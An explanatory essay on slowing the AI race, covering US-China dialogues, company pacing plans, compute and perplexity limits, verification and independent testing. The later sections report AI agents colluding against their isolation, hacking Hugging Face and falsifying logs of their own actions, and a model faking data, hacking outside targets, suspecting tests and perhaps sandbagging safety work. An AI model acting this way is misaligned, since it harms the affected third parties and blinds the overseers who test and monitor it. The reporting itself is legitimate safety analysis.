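| Britain, October 2023 | Coordinated international action on AI safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | "Red lines", such as no AI that copies or improves itself without human approval |
| Venice, September 2024 | National AI safety authorities, plans for emergencies and research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Stronger assurance from developers that advanced AI will stay under human control |

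The statements show that prominent Chinese scientists will publicly endorse limits on AI that many American politicians believe China would never accept. But the statements are not binding, and the signatories do not run the companies that would have to follow them. American developers have kept automating more of their research despite the Beijing red line against AI that improves itself.

The dialogues may have had their clearest influence in China. Yao was among the scholars behind the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in February 2025 as a counterpart to the safety institutes in Britain and the United States, though it cannot order a developer to stop. The launch came five months after the Venice statement called for national authorities. But Britain had founded its institute in 2023, and China had diplomatic reasons to want its own, so the dialogues probably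 helped shape a body that would have existed in some form without them.

In 2024, Founders Pledge planned to continue funding track 2 talks. In the first half of 2026, its fund made five grants for frontier AI, worth about $1.16 million in total, but none was for talks between the United States and China (Founders Pledge, *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026*, 2026). The largest, $500,000, went to FAR.AI to test whether AI models manipulate people. The closest to diplomacy was $301,600 for Future Matters, a Berlin non-profit that helps about 130 organisations coordinate their work on AI policy and biosecurity. The fund may have decided that testing was more urgent, since European regulators were about to gain new powers.

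### Lessons from the Cold War

Founders Pledge uses the missile gap as an example of a race begun by mistake. American forecasters expected the Soviets to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years, and Nikita Khrushchev encouraged that belief by boasting about his missiles. In September 1961, American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. This is more than Founders Pledge's figure but still few enough to support its point.

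However, spy satellites did most to correct the mistake, and unofficial talks played little part. Correcting it did not end the race either. President Kennedy's administration knew the United States was ahead and still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In October 1961 it also announced that the Soviets were behind. A year later Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for that weakness, much as the weaker teams gamble in Armstrong's model.

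People usually cite the Pugwash Conferences as evidence that unofficial talks can do better. Cyrus Eaton, a wealthy industrialist, paid for the first one in 1957, in the Canadian village of Pugwash. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War have met under that name ever since. Founders Pledge claims that the conferences led to several arms control treaties, including the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against missiles.

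The Cuban missile crisis and public anger about radioactive fallout probably did more than the Pugwash conferences to make Kennedy and Khrushchev want a test ban treaty. The American and Soviet governments could not agree on how to detect underground tests, and in 1962 scientists from both countries proposed at Pugwash that sealed, automatic earthquake detectors be placed on each other's territory. Khrushchev took up the idea in his letters to Kennedy. But the two leaders couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow, so they left underground tests out of the treaty, and the detectors were no longer needed.

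There is a stronger case that Pugwash contributed to the 1972 treaty. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still thought it absurd to object to a weapon that only shot down other weapons. For several years, American scientists had been telling their Soviet colleagues, at Pugwash and in a smaller study group that the Ford Foundation funded, that missile defences would make the other side build more missiles to get through. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista uses Soviet sources to argue that these conversations helped change minds in Moscow.

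Sceptics can point to simpler reasons for the change. The Soviet system around Moscow was expensive and did not work well, and the Americans were about to build one that might be better. Soviet leaders could have wanted a limit for these reasons alone. The scientists most likely helped them see why a deal was possible and what it might contain, at a time when they had other reasons to want one.

The Soviet participants could help because they had access to their leaders, which came partly from the state's approval of them. The same may be true in China. Kyle Chan of Brookings said at the event China Daily covered that a "green light from the top" matters a great deal there. A Chinese expert fully independent of the government might speak more freely but would have more trouble getting an official to listen.

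### Bad faith, leaks and talk without action

Participants in track 2 talks may lie or spy for their governments, and a host country could arrest a visitor on false charges. Founders Pledge says organisers can meet in a third country, brief participants on what not to reveal, ask for evidence and compare each claim with other sources. These precautions are sensible but can't help much when an honest scientist doesn't know what a secret government project is doing.

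Former American officials say that official talks on AI safety give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). This argument may win over American hawks, but it also gives the Chinese side a reason to say less.

Talks could also speed up the race by alerting one country to the other's progress. Founders Pledge answers that both governments already know how important AI is, and that a government that lacks information will assume the worst. The first point is even stronger in 2026 than in 2024. But a government that knows AI matters may not know about a particular breakthrough, and the missile gap suggests that exact knowledge can alarm as well as reassure. Organisers can lower this risk by limiting the talks to safety methods and past accidents.

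Another objection is that a slower race would delay technologies that make war less destructive, such as better defences. Founders Pledge thinks competition is more likely to make future wars worse, although these trends are very uncertain.

Hawks also warn that China may prefer talk to action. Kimmel accepts that either government might use talks to look responsible or to delay binding rules, and that the two governments can mean different things by the same words. Xi's call for "secure and controllable" AI, for instance, could refer to protecting users or to protecting China from foreign technology. In 2015 the two countries promised not to support the theft of trade secrets through hacking, but the promise soon failed, partly because it depended on proving what a government had intended. Kimmel proposes starting with threats to both countries that experts can discuss in technical terms,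 such as terrorists using AI to build biological weapons.

He also polled two groups of experts on twelve possible topics for official talks. One group had taken part in official US-China dialogues under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden, and the other was working on AI safety in track 2 talks. Both thought cooperation would be valuable, but the first group gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks. Those were nuclear risk and the use of AI to fix security holes in open-source software. The track 2 group was more hopeful about nearly everything. Its members may know more about AI, but they have never had to get either government to sign an agreement, so donors should not rely on them alone to judge whether the talks are working.

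The hardest problem is reaching decision-makers. Founders Pledge admits that too few Americans from the political right take part in the dialogues, even though, by its account, Republican administrations oversaw most of the important arms control treaties. Some participants told KPBS that the Trump administration pays less attention to track 2 dialogues than its predecessors did. A donor might therefore do more good by getting a few well-connected Republicans into an existing dialogue than by starting another.

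### The official dialogue of 2026

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start official talks on AI. Bessent said at the time that a main aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The two sides held their first discussion in September as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, when Xi visited Washington, the leaders announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The two governments' texts, reprinted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese government calls it AI.

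The incident channel could help if, for example, an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers and Beijing took it for an attack. But the investor Stephen Wu points out in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that somebody has to decide what counts as an incident and who answers the call. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, adds in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. American law is inadequate for this, since even New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is far too slow for a crisis between nuclear powers.

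Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. A few days earlier, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The main result he announced afterwards was an understanding that humans must be involved in any major military action. This understanding is broader than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but no written statement from the summit includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored.

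These agreements don't limit how fast anyone may develop AI. Trump said after the summit that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he also said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. Three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said the military understanding would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

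There is little evidence that track 2 talks led to the official dialogue. The experts in Kimmel's poll favoured biological weapons and non-state actors as topics, and Bessent has proposed discussing both. But Anthropic's Mythos model and the break-ins by OpenAI's agents had put such dangers in the news, so officials could easily have chosen the same topics on their own. Official talks may even have influenced the unofficial ones. Beran, who is about to lead the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, said before the September summit that her organisation would try to build its next unofficial meeting around whatever the two presidents said.

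## Making it possible for companies to slow down together

No government has yet limited how fast companies may develop AI, but several of the companies' leaders say they would slow down if their rivals did. Donors who believe them can fund work on the obstacles to a joint slowdown. The companies have not agreed on which quantity to limit, cannot reliably check each other's compliance, and might break competition law by agreeing to slow down.

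If the race resembles the stag hunt, solving these problems could be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, somebody would also have to punish a company that broke the agreement.

### What the companies have promised

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, 1,300 employees of American frontier developers signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the government to slow the automation of AI development. The Stanford Review reports that Guidelight AI Standards and Encode gave the letter organisational support. Donors who had paid for Encode's lobbying in California therefore helped with the letter, at least indirectly. The newspaper sees a coordinated campaign, but the shared funders and friendships it found don't show that the signatories were insincere.

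Dario Amodei borrowed the letter's title six weeks later, so it probably had some influence on him. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that a more capable swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now, he argued, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

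1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

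Sam Altman said OpenAI would adopt the first step too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk also endorsed the plan, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. Keeping them from the public would slow the race much less, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

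| Proposal | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | At work |
| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | Promised in September |
| Common safety standards | Six companies have accepted audits under a voluntary accord |
| A common limit on speed | None |
| Coordination with China | Official talks and a channel for reporting incidents, but no limit on development |

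Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. They agreed to four layers of safety controls and audits, which the Associated Press reported include internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord has no penalties for a company that fails to comply. Gan predicts that it will not slow development, because a company that passes every audit still gains as much as before by winning the race. The audits could make development safer at the same speed, and could make a later speed limit easier to check because the auditors would already know the companies.

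In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reported on 30 November that embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. The company had also delayed training its next model and begun testing a waiting period before it uses new models for research. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presents these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

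Anthropic has been more guarded with investors. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, noted that the company's stock-market prospectus stated that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". A cautious lawyer would want that sentence whatever the company intended, so it is weak evidence of bad faith. But rivals have good reason to want more than an essay before they slow down.

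### What to limit

The most familiar proposal is a ceiling on the computing power a company may use to train one model. In an 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez (2026) describes a version in which governments raise the ceiling slowly. Inspectors could measure the chips and electricity a company uses because both are physical. But she compares the ceiling to a limit on a car's fuel, which stops working once engineers build a more efficient engine. Companies could similarly find ways to train more capable models with the same computing power.

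Suppose that each year researchers learn to train an equally capable model with a third of the computing power. If the limit on computing power for training stayed fixed, the best permitted model after one year would match one that previously needed three times the limit, and after two years, nine times. Regulators would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year to keep capability from rising. If AI speeds up the research, they would have to make larger cuts each year, and they would learn how large only afterwards.

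This seems to be happening already. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A rule capping the growth of computing power at its old rate would therefore not have prevented any of the acceleration.

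A related problem is that a ceiling on training would miss some of the ways models improve (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). Many rules are based on the assumption that progress comes from scaling up pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. But companies have also improved their models by letting them reason for longer before they answer.

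A limit on the share of research that AI does would come closer to what the employees asked for. Companies already publish such figures. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI says its agents work about three days for every day a human researcher works. But OpenAI also warns that such figures are hard to interpret, because the tasks AI can't do take up more of the researchers' time and slow down the rest of the work. Anthropic's staff guessed in informal polls that its latest model made them around 12 times as productive, while the company's progress had only doubled. A company could also get around the limit by having employees approve an AI's plans without reading them.

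In November 2026, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on a model's perplexity, which measures how well it predicts text it has not seen. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every token, or piece of a word, that might come next. If p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, its loss at that point is −ln p. The average loss over the text is the log-perplexity, and lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of 1 would score 0.

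OpenAI tests its models on a snapshot of its own code. The middle column below shows their scores converted into the typical probability a model assigns to the right token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI associates with the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
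| 0.76 (a recent model) | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.70 to 0.68 | 50% to 51% | New abilities that nobody can yet name |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a score that none will go past until they can monitor AI well enough, for example with a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. They would then set the next limit. He did not name a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

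One clear advantage of perplexity over computing power is that the score reflects more efficient pretraining. But Pachocki admits that it misses improvements from later training and from reasoning. As thezvi points out, GPT-5.2 scores about the same as GPT-4, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI achieved in between.

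Scores are also hard to compare because developers split text into tokens differently, and a model that predicts longer tokens has more to get right each time. Microsoft avoided this problem by testing its own model on OpenAI's text with OpenAI's way of splitting it, and published a score of 0.819. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that developers could instead measure the loss per byte of text, but they would also need test data they could all use.

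A binding limit would also give developers a reason to make their models look less capable than they are. A company near the limit could leave most computer code out of its training data, score badly on a test made of code, and still build a very capable model. An independent body could make this harder by keeping a varied set of texts secret and testing every company's models on it. Donors could probably afford this, and it would be worth doing even before anyone agreed on a limit.

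Anthropic has not published its scores and has said it prefers tests of what models can do. It may also have had little choice, because securities law restricts what it can say until 14 December, after its stock-market debut.

Amodei's preferred law would stop a company from training or deploying a model above certain levels of ability unless its safety had improved to match. He proposes no figures for these levels, which a qualified agency would set. The law would target the danger directly, but it would rely on tests that models can increasingly detect. Rodriguez says that OpenAI's Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested.

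He would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next ones, except for safety work. The wait in Anthropic's trial is only 14 days, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, says Reuters noted the difference. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026, roughly one every month or two. If each had triggered the rule, a 14-day wait would usually have let researchers use a new model before the next one was ready, while a 90-day wait would have kept them one or two models behind.

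The waiting period is probably the easiest of these proposals to check, because an evaluator needs to know when training ended and who used the model afterwards. But somebody still has to decide which models are capable enough for the rule to cover, and the rule slows only the progress that comes from research done by AI.

### How to check

Enforcing a limit on computing power requires knowing where the chips are. A register could start from the manufacturers' sales records and list who owns each advanced chip and where it is. Inspectors could then visit data centres, count the chips and compare the electricity used with what the owner had declared.

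Telling what the chips are doing is harder, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) still listed how to monitor known chips as an open research question. Donors can pay for that research but could hardly pay for a worldwide inspection agency. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, spends roughly €150 million a year on verification, and governments have to give its inspectors the right to enter.

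The most common objection is that a government might train AI secretly in a data centre that never appears in the register. Barnett and Scher think that large training projects are fairly visible at present because they need many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change. Efficiency gains make secret projects easier to hide by reducing the number of chips they need.

A company can also hide its progress without hiding a building. Anthropic's three internal models were stronger than anything it had released, and outsiders who looked only at released models could miss most of the acceleration. thezvi discusses this at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Somebody has to look inside such a company to find out how fast it is progressing.

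Embedded evaluators are supposed to do this. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. They would monitor how the company trains its models, test the finished models, and report any incidents. He writes that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims, in a September essay quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

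METR's study of Anthropic shows some of what an outsider can learn. Its researchers worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to training data, figures on computing power, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. They estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration, though they called the second figure very uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that Anthropic had the right to censor private information and removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

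Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He also said the study had begun well before the embedded-evaluator programme and was separate from it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). So METR's study shows that a company will let outsiders see a great deal, but it doesn't prove that a permanent evaluator can hold the company to a limit.

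Censorship would matter less if the companies agreed on a limit. An evaluator could then report only whether a company was within it, which would reassure rivals without showing them how to catch up. This would also avoid much of the danger in Armstrong's model, where teams that know each other's strength take more risks. But the rivals would have to trust the evaluator, and METR's independence is open to question. The Stanford Review reports that METR began within a research centre founded by Paul Christiano, who roomed with Amodei and worked alongside him in the 2010s. Several evaluators with different backers would be easier to trust than one.

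Evaluation is affordable for large donors. In 2024 the Audacious Project, a group of donors that the conference organiser TED brings together, committed about $17 million to METR. Placing teams inside every frontier developer for years would cost more, mostly in salaries for people the developers also want to hire. If the developers paid instead, the evaluators would have a reason to please them.

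Embedded evaluators are further along than chip inspections, but they can work only at companies that let them in. They would not help with a secret government project, and a company that found the arrangement inconvenient could end it unless the law prevented it.

### Whether companies may agree to slow down

American law forbids competitors to agree to limit output, and companies that do so risk criminal charges and triple damages. A pact to train fewer or weaker models could look like such an agreement, and a safety motive may not protect the companies that sign it. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that price competition would endanger public safety, holding that courts may not excuse an agreement to restrict competition on the ground that competition itself is harmful.

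Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, worries that the possibility of a lawsuit deters companies from cooperating even when the law would allow it. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, runs an information-sharing arrangement. An agreement to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold would be much riskier legally, because it limits output directly. Companies have also had less official guidance since 2024, when the two federal competition agencies' joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors ended. Anthropic asked that year for new guidance on AI safety.

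Felstead suggests that Congress adapt existing laws on joint research and information sharing, or that the agencies explain what they would allow. Companies can already ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan. Donors can pay lawyers to draft an exemption or a model agreement, which might cost only a few salaries. But donors cannot make officials approve either one, and Trump has rejected a slowdown. In September, Amodei still described some of the coordination he wanted as "legally challenging".

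If a law imposed the same limit on every developer, companies wouldn't need an exemption, because they would be obeying a rule rather than agreeing among themselves. Legal protection for such agreements is therefore most valuable if Congress will tolerate a slowdown but can't pass a law requiring one.

Such agreements are banned for good reason, since companies could also use them to keep prices high and newcomers out. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that the race is dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself, especially under a plan from the company that is currently winning. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video start-up Argil, objects that regulating companies with large legal teams lets them write the rules and shut everybody else out. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally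 Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Chinese newspaper Global Times similarly called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies".

Amodei would apply his law only to frontier companies, so a start-up like Argil could ignore it. A newcomer that wanted to reach the frontier would have to pay for audits and evaluators, but these would cost little compared with the chips.

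The choice of limit matters more for competition. If developers agreed not to go below a log-perplexity of 0.70, OpenAI would probably reach that limit early and have to wait, while Microsoft, at 0.819, could catch up. A waiting period between models would leave the gaps between companies roughly as they are. Donors who fear a cartel should therefore prefer a fixed limit that applies to everyone, although the leading companies may refuse to sign it because it would let their rivals catch up.

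### Preparing to stop altogether

Amodei says stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because it would give up great benefits and might let authoritarian states get ahead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett and Scher work, thinks slowing frontier development would not be enough. Barnett and Scher expect systems much smarter than people to escape human control by default and probably cause human extinction. They want the world to gain the ability to stop all frontier development and, at some point, to use it.

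An "Off Switch" is the ability to halt dangerous AI development. Governments would need to know where the important chips are, monitor their use and have the legal power to shut down dangerous work. They would also have to protect existing models and the methods for training them, because anyone who stole either could continue development during the halt. The halt would last until researchers had good reason to think development could safely resume, which might take decades.

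Barnett and Scher compare this plan with three alternatives. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as low under a halt, and medium if countries slow one another's progress by threatening sabotage. They rate it high if the United States races ahead with a national project, or if governments leave companies largely alone. These ratings are their own judgements, and someone less convinced that advanced AI would escape control would rank the options differently. They concede that a halt would be hard to arrange, would delay AI's benefits and would not be a complete strategy.

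Most of their agenda consists of about 400 research questions rather than finished designs. They ask, for instance, how much computing power a dangerous project would need in future, which chips governments would have to monitor during a halt, and what governments could control besides chips. They also ask how to win support from countries that don't yet share their fears.

This research costs much less than building what it describes. In late 2025 the institute set out to raise $6 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match the first $1.6 million. Even donors who oppose a halt could use some of the results, since a modest limit on computing power also depends on finding chips and knowing what they are being used for.

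But a halt could withstand much less cheating. If ten developers agree to wait 90 days between models and one secretly waits only 30, it gains a couple of months on each model. If the whole world stops for twenty years and one country secretly continues, that country could end up with the only superintelligent AI. The inspectors would have to find nearly every large project, and keep finding them as better methods let each project use fewer chips.

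## Independent tests, public ratings and pressure from staff and voters

A joint limit requires companies or governments to agree. Donors don't need their agreement to pay people to find out what developers are doing and tell the public. A frontier developer depends on customers, recruits, investors and a public that tolerates its work. If they all learn that it has been reckless, it may lose more by rushing than it gains.

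The loss would have to be large or nearly certain. In the first worked example, where the prize was 100, a developer gained 20.5 by being Fast. If outsiders catch only one reckless developer in four, a developer must stand to lose more than 82 from exposure before it prefers to be Careful. In the stag-hunt example, where being Fast brings a smaller gain, a loss of just over 10 would be enough.

Philanthropic money influences developers in four ways. Independent testers tell managers and officials about a danger, ideally before a release. Published scores let buyers, journalists and investors compare companies. Employees who speak out reveal what outsiders can't see, and if enough staff leave, work slows. Campaigns influence a company mostly through politicians, who can regulate it or refuse it permission to build.

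### The inquiries into the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, and the company then invited METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would be scored. Some had also learned to falsify records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records the researchers evaluated contained small falsifications. Before this investigation, people had believed only one or two agents were involved, according to the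 Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for the inquiry and limited the dates it covered. The inquiry did not cover earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments. METR wrote that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

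METR admits in a footnote that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that its researchers knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outside testers. This influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. Testers that depend on companies for access will always face this pressure, however honest their staff are.

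On LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* accused OpenAI of demanding very restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent inquiry. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and a law to require it if companies refuse. METR has since called for deeper inquiries too. It wants investigators to establish whether training caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI had kept its remedies out of the July inquiry.

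OpenAI slowed down after the incident. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold and moved staff to security and safety, at "significant cost and delays to frontier research". It also began requiring that its more capable models' written reasoning be monitored whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or in tests. If staff receive a severe alert and can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

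It is much harder to show that METR and Redwood caused any of this. OpenAI found the agents through its own security monitoring, and Hugging Face had already disclosed an attack. OpenAI announced the training pause on 18 August, eight days before the outside report came out. But by then the investigators had finished all three visits and given the company private reports, so they may have had some influence. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says only that their assessment "informed its own analysis".

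The break-in and the hacking ability of its next model each gave OpenAI reason enough to act. Donors can more safely claim that they helped the public understand the incident. OpenAI published its account on the same day as the outside researchers, and it had good reason to be frank because theirs was about to appear. The slowdown was also brief. *GPT-6 Astra*, a review on LessWrong, quotes an OpenAI statement that it had been training a new internal model since 28 August, two days after the reports appeared.

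### The release of Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra a week later, and outside testers had a chance to influence the release. Before the launch, the evaluator Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version, and on two of them it could use the model heavily and read its written reasoning. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

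This large apparent improvement is hard to interpret because Astra's reasoning often included the suspicion that it was being tested. This happened in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one. Given this and the short time available, Apollo thought that the low rates of misbehaviour were not "substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, saw worse behaviour. It gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to be available by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. In some of these runs, it invented identities to get malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered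 that the setting might be simulated, and the institute could not yet tell how much this affected its behaviour.

OpenAI (2026) published these findings in Astra's system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, and released the model anyway. It also disclosed that Astra's misbehaviour would be harder for monitors to detect from its written reasoning. OpenAI said it was still confident because Astra respected restrictions more often than Sol in its own tests.

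Transformer called the launch irresponsible and quoted two OpenAI researchers who had said publicly that they were worried. One feared that Astra was deliberately doing poor work on safety tasks it disliked. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the government had tested the model and asked for no changes, according to *GPT-6 Astra*.

OpenAI had some reason to compare Astra with Sol, because customers were already using Sol. If Astra really is better behaved, replacing Sol with it could prevent some harm. But Astra is also much better at hacking, so it could do more damage when it misbehaves. OpenAI, which wanted to sell Astra, decided how to weigh the better behavior against the greater hacking ability.

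Something similar happened with an earlier model, GPT-5.5. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in the model's safeguards, but the UK institute could not verify the final version. In both cases, nobody required OpenAI to wait until the testers were more certain.

Testing probably does more when the results go to someone who can block or delay a release. Zico Kolter's committee at the OpenAI Foundation can order a delay, and he says it has twice asked for one. Donors can pay for more testers and better tests, but they can't extend testers' access to a model from three days to three months.

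### Grading the companies

Twice a year the Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and "existential safety", which covers plans for keeping control of AI more capable than people. The institute writes in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that competition may reward profit over safety, so it wants comparable grades to create "reputational pressure" in favor of safety.

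| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | F | D | F |

The leading companies' grades rose during 2025 and then stopped rising. Small changes in grade mean little, as OpenAI fell from C+ to C in July 2026 because its score dropped from 2.31 to 2.28. Meta received a failing grade in 2024 but had climbed to fourth place by 2026, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

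The companies have changed at least one thing the index measures by telling the graders more. Five of the eight answered the institute's questionnaire for the December 2025 edition, which Cumming (2025) called a win for transparency. But answering a questionnaire doesn't slow a company down. The Independent reported that no company scored above a D for existential safety in the same edition.

The July 2026 reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic dropped its commitment in February, but its overall score fell only from 2.67 to 2.66 and it stayed in first place. It may have improved in other ways. But because the score averages many measures, a company can make up for a broken commitment with better documents,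 and one that cared only about its rank would have had little reason to keep the commitment.

The graders rely on public material and what companies tell them, so they can miss what goes wrong inside a company. In the July 2026 edition, they moved OpenAI to first place in risk assessment and praised its broad set of tests and its use of outside testers. Within days, OpenAI's agents escaped during one of those tests. A team at OpenAI had noticed some of the warning signs in late May, but the graders had no way to know that. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly warns buyers that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs.

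The grades also work only if somebody acts on them. The three leaders got a C+ and two Cs, which gives customers little reason to switch from one to another. Donors might get more from a separate grade for commitments that slow a developer down, such as a minimum period of outside testing. They could then ask large buyers, such as governments and universities, to require such commitments.

### Staff who speak out or leave

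Employees know more about a developer than any outside grader does, and developers compete hard to hire them. But an employee who speaks out risks being sued and losing their career and valuable shares. Donors can pay for legal advice, living costs and safe ways to contact officials or journalists.

The clearest case of pressure changing a company's decision came in May 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI, refused to sign an agreement never to criticise it, even though he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. Vox then published an investigation into these agreements, and within days OpenAI was telling former employees that it would not enforce them. Philanthropy partly funds Vox's Future Perfect section, which ran the story, so donors may deserve a little of the credit, although Kokotajlo had refused without any promise of help from them.

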